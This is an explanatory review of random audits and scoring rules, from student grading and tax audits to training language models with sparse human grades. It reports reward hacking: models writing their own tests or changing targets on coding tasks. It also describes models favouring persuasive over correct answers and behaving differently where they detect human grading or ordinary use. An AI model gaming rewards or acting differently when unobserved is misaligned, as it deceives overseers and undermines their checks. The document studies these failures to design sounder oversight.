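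The optimal scheme sometimes leaves students who reported "good" unchecked even when an assistant has already graded the assignment. In the 40%-bad example, suppose every student faced the 22.7% rate. Always writing "good" would earn 13.1% of R, while careful grading would earn 12.6% after subtracting the effort of reading. To make careful grading worthwhile again, the assistants would have to grade more assignments. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using every available grade always increases the total workload when one grade is more common than the other. An instructor therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring some of the assistants' grades.

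The optimal audit rates depend on how common good assignments are, how accurate the graders are and how much effort it takes them to read an assignment. The theory allows accuracy and effort to differ between students, but assumes that the instructor knows both. An instructor who doesn't would be safer with rates somewhat above the minimum.

### Comparing students with each other

An instructor could also use peer prediction and reward unaudited students for agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues argue that this increases the number of spot checks needed, even though peer prediction itself takes none of the assistants' time.

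In the example with 40% bad assignments, suppose a student earns R for matching the assistant if she is audited, or for matching a classmate if she is not. If everyone reads carefully, they match 82% of the time and earn an average of 76% of R after subtracting the effort of reading. If everyone writes "good" without reading, they match 58% of the time when audited and every time when not. The students as a group are better off not reading until the audit rate reaches 57%. If unaudited students received a fixed payment instead, an audit rate of 25% would be enough to make reading worthwhile.

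Many newer methods use other assignments to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance and then subtract it, so writing "good" every time earns nothing. But students can also grade by something they notice at a glance, such as an essay's length or formatting. Their grades then vary between essays and still match, so a scoring method that uses only the grades can't distinguish this from agreement about the argument.

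Gao and colleagues prove that this limits every method that uses only students' reports and works without knowing how their impressions are related. If careful reading takes effort and easier impressions are available, there are always cases in which all the students would be better off using the easy ones. They also prove that adding peer comparisons to spot checks can't lower the audit rate needed to make careful grading the best outcome for students if, without audits, students would do better by all relying on the easy impression even when careful reading took no effort. Every suitable method they knew of met this condition under their assumptions about the easy impression and the reward for a checked report.

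When unaudited work earns a fixed payment, the required audit rate makes careful reading a student's best choice whatever her classmates do. Under peer comparison, careful grading can be stable at a much lower rate, even zero, because a student who expects her classmates to read carefully does better by doing the same. The higher rate in this comparison is needed to stop the class from settling on an easier way to grade. Gao and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether people settle on one. Several experiments with peer prediction found honest reports, but one found that participants coordinated on uninformative reports.

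Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, argue for peer methods. They rate each method by the share of tasks an organiser would have to check to get the same effort for the same total pay. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers on each item and accuracy rates taken from a real crowdsourcing job. Each worker's pay rose with the number of other workers they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, two simple methods, one that rewarded agreement and one that gave larger rewards for agreement on rarer answers, did better than checking 60% of the tasks. More complex methods did slightly worse than checking 50%. All the methods did poorly when workers made little effort, because an organiser learns little from comparing one careless answer with another.

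Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions. Gao's model adds up payments task by task instead of ranking people, fixes the size of the payments, and assumes that people who make no effort all get the same impression of each item. In the simulation, by contrast, workers who made no effort gave random answers, so they rarely agreed. The simulation also assumed that workers honestly reported what they saw.

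The shared impression seems to matter most. In the grading example, doubling all the rewards halves the audit rate needed with a fixed payment, from 25% to 12.5%. With simple peer matching, the rate falls only from 57% to 50%, and no increase in rewards brings it below 43%, because larger rewards also make it more profitable to agree without reading. Xu and colleagues accept that easy impressions are a serious problem. For instance, someone rating a language model's answers can tell whether an answer sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true. Peer comparison is therefore most useful when careless people make unrelated mistakes, and an organiser may need spot checks to find out whether they do.

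### The economics of costly checks

Economists have studied similar problems in lending, insurance and tax. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model, a borrower knows how much her business has earned, but the lender has to pay for an inspection to find out. The best contract without random inspections looks like an ordinary loan. If the borrower owes 40 and says she has earned at least 40, she pays 40 without an inspection. If she says she has earned less, the lender inspects and takes whatever she has. She can't gain by lying, because any claim that would reduce her payment leads to an inspection.

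Inspecting every low claim is expensive. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random inspections do better, and that people who pass an inspection should be rewarded. Suppose an insurer wants to pay honest claimants 10 on average and inspects half of all claims. If it pays 10 for every claim that isn't proved false, a liar expects 5. If it pays 4 to claimants it doesn't inspect and 16 to those who pass an inspection, honest claimants still average 10, but a liar expects only 2. Claimants who dislike risk would prefer a smaller gap, so the insurer has to balance deterrence against the uncertainty it creates for honest claimants.

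### The fewest audits when penalties have a limit

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to students who sit an exam at home and report their own scores. Each student wants the highest grade she can get, and the instructor can call some students in to verify their scores. The instructor wants honesty to be a best strategy for each student whatever the others do, and wants no honest student to get less than she deserves. No grade can be lower than -L, where L is the largest penalty allowed.

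Suppose first that a check always reveals the true score. Meir and colleagues set a cutoff g. Students who claim g or less all receive g, without a check. A student who claims a higher score r receives r unless a check shows that she lied, in which case she receives -L. The chance of a check is

q = (r - g)/(r + L).

A liar who claims r receives r with probability 1 - q and -L with probability q, for an average of r - q × (r + L). The formula sets q so that this average equals g for every claim. Since every student can get at least g by being honest, nobody gains by lying. The checks become more frequent as the claim rises because a liar gets more from a higher claim if it succeeds.

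| Claimed score | g = 0, L = 0 | g = 0.5, L = 0 | g = 0.5, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 38% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The cutoff reduces the number of checks but inflates the weakest students' grades. If true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 0.5 with L = 0 would require checking about 15% of students and would raise the average grade by 0.125. A larger penalty would reduce the number of checks without inflating grades more.

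No other scheme that meets the instructor's requirements can do better on both counts. Under any such scheme, let g be the highest average grade a liar can get. Honest students must receive at least g, or they would lie too, so every student who deserves less gets an inflated grade. To hold a liar who claims r to an average of g, the instructor must also check that claim with at least the probability in the formula. The cutoff scheme inflates grades and checks claims only as much as these limits require. If a cheat can lose only her grade, a student who deserves zero has nothing to lose and would lie if she had any chance of getting away with it. When some students deserve zero, the instructor therefore has to check everyone to avoid inflating any grades.

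Meir and colleagues also apply the formula to US tax brackets from 2013, treating the share of income a person keeps as the grade. The top rate was just under 40%, so everyone was supposed to keep at least 0.6. If the cutoff were 0.6 and cheats lost their whole income, the tax authority could collect the right amount from everyone by auditing 30% of people. It would audit a third of those who claimed to owe 10%, and 40% of those who claimed to owe nothing. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 would cap the top tax rate at 25% and reduce the audits to 14.6% of people. The average person would keep an extra 0.3% of income. That average gives each person equal weight regardless of income, so the loss of revenue could be proportionally larger if people in the top brackets earned much more than everyone else.

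On the SAT, the US college entrance test, the scheme could keep average inflation below 5% of the grade while checking only 20% of students. The scheme works better when most scores are close together, because a cutoff below most of them inflates few grades and still lets typical claims be checked less often.

An instructor who doesn't know the distribution of scores can estimate it from the claims. She has to set each student's cutoff using only the other students' claims, so that no student can influence the formula applied to their own claim. With n students, this adds at most 1/n to the target for average inflation and requires no more checks than if she had known the distribution.

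### When a check can be wrong

A student who deserves 0.8 might get 0.7 when she retakes the exam, so an instructor who punished every mismatch would punish honest students. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because a student gets the best average grade by claiming the score she expects. Meir and colleagues use the rule 2rs - r^2, where r is the claim and s is the score in the check. This differs from the Brier reward only by an amount that doesn't depend on r.

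Scoring only the audited students fails here because the unaudited ones receive whatever they claim. If the audit rate is q, each student in effect has an outside stake of 1 - q per unit of her report. At an audit rate of 20%, a student who deserves 0.5 expects 0.45 if she reports honestly and 0.80 if she claims 1.

Checking higher claims more often doesn't solve the problem. A student who deserves zero could claim 0.1 and receive 0.1 if she isn't checked, or -0.01 on average if she is. Only a check rate of at least 91% would stop her, and for a claim of 0.01 the rate would have to be at least 99%. The rate also can't fall as claims rise, because students would then claim more to avoid a check, so the instructor has to check everyone.

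Meir and colleagues state the same result for a scheme that adds a fixed bonus to unaudited grades, but their proof reverses an inequality in that case. With a bonus, a student who is audited loses the bonus even if she deserves zero, and an audit rate that starts at zero and rises with the claimed grade at the right speed can keep everyone honest. But such a scheme doesn't always give honest students the grade they deserve on average. With a bonus of 0.25, a student who deserved 0.5 would average only about 0.39.

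Their own solution changes the grades of audited and unaudited students together, so that the *average* of the two is a proper score. In the simplest version, the chance of a check equals the claim r. An unaudited student receives 1/4 + r, and an audited one receives 2s - 3/4. If a student's true average score is t, she expects

r × (2t - 3/4) + (1 - r) × (1/4 + r) = 1/4 + 2rt - r^2.

The right-hand side also equals 1/4 + t^2 - (r - t)^2, so her best claim is r = t. A student who deserves 0.8 expects a grade of 0.89 if she is honest, and 0.85 if she claims either 0.6 or 1. Neither the audited grade nor the unaudited grade would keep her honest by itself, because the audited grade doesn't depend on her claim and the unaudited grade rises with it. Her incentive to be honest comes from combining them, with the chance of a check setting how much each counts toward her expected grade.

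If a student deserves a grade of t and reports honestly, their average grade is too high by (t - 0.5)^2. This is zero for a student who deserves 0.5 and 0.25 for one who deserves 0 or 1. If deserved grades were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the instructor would have to check half of the students, and the average inflation would be 0.083. The cutoff scheme, with a cutoff of about 0.41 and no negative grades, would have the same average inflation with only about 23% of students checked, but it relies on the checks always being right.

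Larger penalties can reduce both the number of checks and the inflation. In another version, the chance of a check is half the square root of the claim. With evenly spread scores, the instructor would check a third of the students, and the average inflation would be 0.048. But the lowest possible grade would fall from -0.75 to -3.85, and an unchecked student who claimed 1 would receive 3.15. An organiser could make such payments more easily in money than in exam grades.

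When checks are noisy and no grade can be negative, Meir and colleagues suspect that the instructor can do no better than choose at random whether to check a student or give her full marks. This is the purely random audit again, with a fixed grade of 1 for every unaudited student. Students would have no reason to lie, but an instructor who could check only 20% of them would have to give the other 80% full marks, whatever they claimed.

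## Training AI models on sparse human grades

Students and forecasters respond to a scoring rule because they want the reward, but a reward can also change a language model directly. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so over many rounds it tends to move the model towards the behaviour that earns the most reward on average.

Suppose a model answers questions and states a confidence r with each answer. People grade a random 2% of the answers, with y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail. If a human grade costs 50 times as much as producing an answer, grading 2% of the answers doubles the total cost. The developer wants the model to behave as if people had graded every answer.

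Damani and colleagues used a suitable reward for a graded answer, y - (y - r)^2, where y is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and r is the model's reported probability that it passes. This reward equals 2yr - r^2. If people pass a share p of a group of answers that the model can't tell apart, the model's best report for each answer is r = p.

### Three ways to use a few grades

*Graded-only training* uses only the answers that people graded. If the model produces 10,000 answers in a round and people grade a random sample of about 200, the other 98% contribute nothing to the update. Because the sample is random, the update points on average in the same direction as it would with 10,000 human grades, but it is much noisier.

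*Reward-model training* uses the human grades to train a second model, which predicts how a person would grade any answer. This reward model scores all 10,000 answers, so the updates are less noisy. But the language model now scores best by reporting the reward model's prediction as its confidence. If the reward model predicts 0.7 for answers that people pass 60% of the time, the language model does best to report 0.7. Training also makes such errors more common, because answers that the reward model overrates earn more reward.

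*Corrected training* has a judge grade every answer and uses the random human grades to correct it. It applies the baseline correction derived earlier for audited scores. Let j be the judge's grade and R(y, r) = 2yr - r^2. The estimated update, which specialists call a policy gradient, is

(1/N) × Σ {R(j, r) + (A/q) × [R(y, r) - R(j, r)]} × ∇ log π.

Here π is the probability that the model produces a particular output (an answer and its confidence), and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability fastest. The sum runs over all N outputs. The expression in curly brackets is the corrected reward, which equals the judge's reward when no human grades the answer. As with audited scores, the correction is right on average however bad the judge is, so the update has the same average as under full human grading. The judge can be a reward model trained on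 earlier human grades.

### A judge that is too generous

Suppose the judge passes 80% of a class of answers and people pass 60%. People reject a quarter of the answers that the judge passes, and they agree with the judge about the ones it fails. If the judge's grades are the only reward, the model does best to report 0.8. With corrections, and q = 0.02, the rewards are:

| What happens to the answer | Share of answers | Reward if r = 0.6 | Reward if r = 0.8 |
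|---|---|---|---|
| The judge fails it | 20% | -0.36 | -0.64 |
| The judge passes it and no person rejects it | 79.6% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The judge passes it and a person rejects it | 0.4% | -59.16 | -79.04 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The best probability to report is 0.6, even though only one answer in 250 gets a correction, because each correction counts 50 times. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge passes 8,000. People grade about 200 of the 10,000 and find about 40 that the judge passed but should have failed. These 40 count as 2,000 answers, which leaves 6,000 passes.

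The correction also changes which answers the model learns to give. Suppose the model could also write a plainer kind of answer that both the judge and people pass 70% of the time. If the model reports its confidence accurately, an answer earns the square of its pass rate. Judge-only training therefore favours the first kind, which earns 0.64 against 0.49, while corrected training favours the plainer kind, which earns 0.49 against 0.36.

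Large corrections make training noisy. Corrected training needs about 25,000 answers, 500 of them graded by people, to estimate the human pass rate for this one class with a standard error of 0.02. Training only on graded answers would need 600 human grades. The saving is small because this judge gets about one answer in five wrong.

Many training programs update the model after a few hundred answers. In a batch of 256, people would grade about five. In 36% of such batches they would find none of the judge's mistakes, and the update would push the confidence towards 0.8. Batches with a correction would push it hard the other way. Averaging over many batches gives the right confidence.

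### Earlier work on scarce rewards

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* in 2016. The learner observes its reward in only a small share of episodes but has to do well in all of them. He also suggested having people evaluate a system's decisions occasionally and at random. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) links random selection to the counterfactual oracle.

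In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to supply the rewards. People had to judge less than 1% of what the systems did. The researchers favoured pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, rather than choosing purely at random.

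In *active reinforcement learning*, the learner decides when to see its reward and takes a penalty each time it does. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) justifies this setup by the human labour needed to provide rewards. A good learner should look at a reward only if the information will improve its later choices by more than the penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) notes that calculating the value of that information exactly is impractical, even when the learner only chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, so it tests rules of thumb.

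*Monitored decision processes* generalize the idea. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a learner can press a button to turn monitoring on. It then sees its rewards but receives a penalty. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who leaves the room. The learner no longer sees any rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

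A learner in this setting should therefore count rewards it can't see. If it treated them as zero, it could gain by avoiding the supervisor whenever it expected a bad grade, like the forecaster who reported 0 to avoid an audit. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if, for example, rewards are never observable. This is an extreme failure of positivity that no amount of exploration can fix.

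### Experiments with random grades

The reward for honest confidence works well when a program can grade every answer. Damani and colleagues also trained a model on 15,000 maths problems. On maths tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the reward for honest confidence, while accuracy was almost the same (72.9% and 72.7%).

They also show that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier term. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, right or wrong. A model that is right half the time and says so earns 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose.

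In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested corrected training with trusted labels on only a random 1% to 30% of the examples. In one experiment, they trained reward models on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They kept the human choice for 5% of the pairs and had other models judge the rest. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

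| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and judge labels pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Pooling the labels without a correction helps when the judge is good and hurts when it is bad. The unbiased correction never does worse than the human labels alone. ABC-Align does best in every row, including the last, where the judge was an untrained network that agreed with people only by chance. That judge's labels contain no information about human preferences, so the gain there must have another cause. ABC-Align may have reduced noise by giving the few human labels less weight.

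It does this by multiplying the human correction by a number a between 0 and 1, chosen during training. Frankel and colleagues prove that with a = 1, the unbiased choice, the noise usually has a floor that depends on the number of human labels, no matter how many judge labels the developer adds. A smaller a lowers the floor but lets some of the judge's bias through. In the example with the generous judge, the best confidence becomes

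0.8 - 0.2a.

In that example, their formula for minimizing the error of a single update gives a = 0.98 with 200 human grades per update and a = 0.57 with only five. The best reports would then be 0.60 and 0.69, respectively. Over many updates, noise tends to cancel but bias does not, so the a that is best for one update can leave a lasting error in the model's confidence. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that removes the bias over time.

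Language model training showed similar benefits. When 5% of the labels were trusted, a model trained on preference pairs reached 72% accuracy, against 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone. The judge's labels in this test were human labels with a random 10% reversed, so its mistakes were easier to correct than a systematic preference for long answers would be. In a reinforcement learning test on school maths, where a program supplied the trusted grades, accuracy was 72.1% with trusted grades for 5% of the prompts and 75.2% with 30%. None of these tests measured whether a model's stated confidence was accurate.

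*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why a developer needs some trusted grades. Suppose that in one case every answer the judge passes is right, and in another some of those answers are wrong. If the judge gives the same grades in both cases, the training records are also the same, so no analysis of them can show which case is true. More grades from the same judge don't help.

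As a remedy, they audited answers at random with known probabilities of 100%, 50% and 25%, weighted the results by one over the probability, and used them to correct the updates. When they trained a language model on the judge's grades alone, its reward rose while its answers became less accurate. The correction reversed this. Their theory assumes that the judge never rejects a correct answer, but many real judges do.

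### When normalization undoes the weights

Inverse-probability weighting can make rewards correct on average, but training programs often process those rewards further. A popular method called GRPO has the model answer each prompt several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this division can undo the weighting.

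Suppose an audit gives one of a group's eight answers a reward of -59. That reward greatly increases the group's standard deviation, so after the division the answer scores only about -2.5, and the other seven score about +0.35 each. A reward of -5,900 would give nearly the same scores, so the weight of 50 has lost most of its effect. The program then reinforces the other seven answers, including any that contain the same mistake but weren't audited.

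Li and colleagues studied this with models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. In one task, a model could write its own test function, which the judge ran, so even useless code could pass. The audit was a stronger program that ran the real tests. In a group of four undetected cheats and four honest failures from another task, full auditing would push the model away from cheating with a strength of 0.468, and no auditing would push it towards cheating by the same amount. Weighted random audits of 28% of the passing answers would still push it slightly towards cheating, by 0.016.

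Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the correct average. So does a method that audits whole groups, normalizes the pre-audit and post-audit rewards separately, and applies the weight to their difference. Frankel and colleagues likewise normalize the trusted and judge rewards separately before combining them.

A random audit scheme can have the correct average update and still train a worse model. In the second task, where the model could change the target number it was supposed to reach, two weighted random schemes reduced cheating, but their final models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than those from a targeted scheme with the same audit budget. One of the two schemes used the method for whole groups, which has the same average update as auditing every answer. Auditing every answer gave results within about two points of the targeted scheme,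 so Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the noise of the random audits and the way the scheme allocated them, not to the average update. The example with five human grades per batch has even more noise.

### Choosing which outputs to grade

The targeted scheme in that study first audits the groups of answers with the fewest passes. GRPO reinforces a cheat most strongly in these groups, because few other answers to the same prompt earn as high a reward. The scheme also gives a caught cheat a lower reward than an ordinary failure. In the test-function task, it reduced cheating to almost nothing within about ten updates. Random audits with the same penalty but no weights used about twice as many audits, and 46% to 56% of answers were cheats at the end of training.

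The scheme is good at stopping cheating, but it would not by itself produce honest confidence reports, because it leaves many groups with no chance of an audit and deliberately penalizes mistakes more heavily than they warrant.

*RLTHF* (2025) chooses examples for people to check by how likely the language model judge is to be wrong. The judge first labels all the data. A reward model trained on those labels then helps find the ones that look like mistakes, and people correct them. The process repeats with the improved labels. This can clean up a dataset efficiently, but the corrected examples don't represent the rest.

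In the example with the generous judge, suppose people check 200 of the 10,000 answers, chosen because they look suspicious, and find 150 that the judge wrongly passed. Correcting only those answers would lower the pass rate from 80% to 78.5%. Treating the 200 as a random sample, and so counting each mistake 50 times, would lower it from 80% to 5%. The true pass rate is 60%, which the developer could estimate by adding a random sample or by giving every answer a known chance of selection, with higher chances for the suspicious ones.

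Other studies use human labels that already exist. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*) start with an AI judge's labels for many pairs of answers and use a smaller human-labelled set to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. The human-labelled answers may come from a different language model, so they weight each pair by how much more likely the current model is than that model to produce the two answers. If the current model is twice as likely to produce each answer, the pair gets a weight of four. They report that their methods did nearly as well as using only human labels when they trained models to write summaries, hold short conversations and produce text with a given sentiment.

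These weights correct for a difference between two language models, while audit weights correct for the auditor's choice of which predictions to score. The models' probabilities may also have to be estimated. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers some protection against errors, because its method works, given enough data, if either its model of human preferences or its model of how the answers arose is right. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applies the same principle to training objectives more generally.

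The studies differ in who supplied the trusted grades as well as in how they chose what to grade:

| Study | Source of trusted grades | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | A program | Every answer |
| Frankel and colleagues | Existing human preferences, or a program for maths | A random share of known size |
| Moya and colleagues | Labels of correct and incorrect answers | Random audits with known probabilities |
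| Li and colleagues | A stronger program | Random audits with known probabilities, compared with targeted ones |
| *RLTHF* | People | Labels that looked wrong |
| Xia and colleagues | People | Existing data, weighted to match the current model |

None of these experiments had people grade a random sample of a model's new answers while it was learning to state its confidence. The evidence for corrected training on human grades therefore comes from separate tests of the method's parts.

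### What gradient descent finds

Training a model with a proper scoring rule may not make its reports honest, even if honest reports score best. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes many small changes to the network instead of searching every possible behaviour for the best one. These changes may stop short of the optimum or produce habits that work only on questions like those in training.

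Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration gap of only 0.03 on HotpotQA, but the gap averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. That was smaller than the 0.46 from right-or-wrong training but still large. When the model gave several contradictory answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

They also separated the effect of the reward from the effect of asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a gap of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when the model was asked to reason about its uncertainty. A model trained with the Brier term had a gap of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning. Most of the reduction therefore came from the reward, in an experiment where every answer had a grade.

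Sparse grades make the optimum harder to reach because training programs often limit the size of each update to keep training stable. Most updates in corrected training follow the judge, and the rare corrections are most likely to exceed the limit. If the limit cut each correction to a fifth of its proper size, the best confidence in the example would be 0.76 instead of 0.6. Li and colleagues note that such limits, and optimizers that adapt their step sizes, can bias the changes to the model even if the estimated gradient is unbiased.

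### Do weights still matter in large networks?

Giving some training examples larger weights can have little lasting effect on a neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers and other networks with weights that favoured one class over another by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios it had vanished by the end.

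A large network can often classify every training example correctly. Once it does, giving some of them more weight no longer changes which ones it gets right. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain this effect theoretically for networks that can separate the classes in their training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found, in tests on synthetic data and photographs, that weighting had an effect early in training that later declined.

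The effect depends on how developers train the network. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' influence, while randomly switching off parts of the network during training did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that stopping training early can also preserve their influence. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the weights' fading influence to the usual loss function, which falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident in the right class. With a loss that falls more slowly, the weights still matter after the network has fitted all the data.

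These experiments trained classifiers, usually by showing them the same examples many times. Reward models are trained in much the same way, so the effect of weights that compensate for uneven human grading may fade there too. Reinforcement learning usually draws new answers for each update, so the model has less chance to memorize them. But if a developer stored the 10,000 answers from the earlier example and trained on them repeatedly, a large network could memorize the 40 graded mistakes. It could then report a confidence near 0 for those mistakes but still report about 0.8 for new answers of the same kind. Using each graded answer only once or a few times reduces this risk.

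### Grades that go out of date

The language model changes during training, so a correction that was accurate at the start may be wrong later. Suppose the judge's pass rate is 20 points higher than the human pass rate at first, so the developer subtracts 20 points from it. If the model then learns to write answers that the judge passes 95% of the time and people pass 50% of the time, the developer will estimate a human pass rate of 75%. A new random sample of human grades would show that it is about 50%.

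The same problem affects a reward model trained on old answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists bias, overconfidence and changes in the data as ways an AI judge can distort training.

Weighting each old grade by how much more likely the current model is than the old one to give that answer can help when the model has changed only slightly. For long answers, the weights quickly become impractical. If the current model is 5% more likely to choose each of the 200 words in an answer, it is about 17,000 times more likely to produce the whole answer. A few old grades would then dominate the estimate.

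A simpler approach is to keep collecting grades and discard the old ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) rechecks answers that a rule-based grader rejected and uses recent disagreements to estimate how often the grader rejects correct answers. Correcting the updates with this running estimate did better than the rechecks alone in 22 of 24 comparisons. The rechecks were automatic, so they could keep up with training, but human grades that take a day to arrive may apply to an outdated version of the model.

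### Learning to predict the grader

With corrected training, a model scores best by reporting the probability that a person will pass its answer. If people make mistakes, this isn't the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose people pass 60% of a class of answers but only 50% are correct. An honest forecast of the human grade is 60%, and it would still be 60% if people graded every answer instead of 2% of them.

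The reward also favours answers that people are likely to accept. Suppose a careful answer is correct 70% of the time, but people find it hard to follow and pass it only 60% of the time. A more persuasive answer is correct 40% of the time and passes 75% of the time. If the model predicts these grades accurately, the careful answer gets an average reward of 0.36 and the persuasive one 0.56. Training would therefore favour the persuasive answer, with a stated confidence of 75% when its chance of being right is 40%.

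Random audits can help here only if the auditors are better than the graders. A developer could treat ordinary human grades as another cheap judge and have experts regrade a random 10% of them. If 2% of answers got a human grade, experts would see one answer in 500, and each expert correction would count 500 times. This would correct the graders' mistakes on average, provided the experts could recognize them, but would add even more noise. In the maths and programming experiments by Frankel, Li and their colleagues, programs checked the answers, so the results don't show how a model would respond to human graders it could persuade.

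### When a model can recognize the graded outputs

Random selection for human grading also has to be unpredictable to the model. Suppose a developer has people grade only answers to prompts from a special test set, all written in the same format. The model could learn to report 0.6 on prompts in that format, where it gets human corrections, and 0.8 on all others, where only the judge grades it. This could happen without the model planning it or detecting the human grading, because training rewards different reports on the two kinds of prompt. The developer would see accurate confidence on every answer that people graded.

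Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, even when the test prompts vary. Frankel and colleagues' method avoids obvious differences between prompts with and without trusted grades by drawing both from the same source. A developer can go further by selecting answers for grading only after the model has produced them, so that nothing in the prompt can reveal the choice and grades are unpredictable during training. Once people start using the model, however, training grades may stop, and a model that can distinguish ordinary use from training could report its confidence differently during ordinary use.
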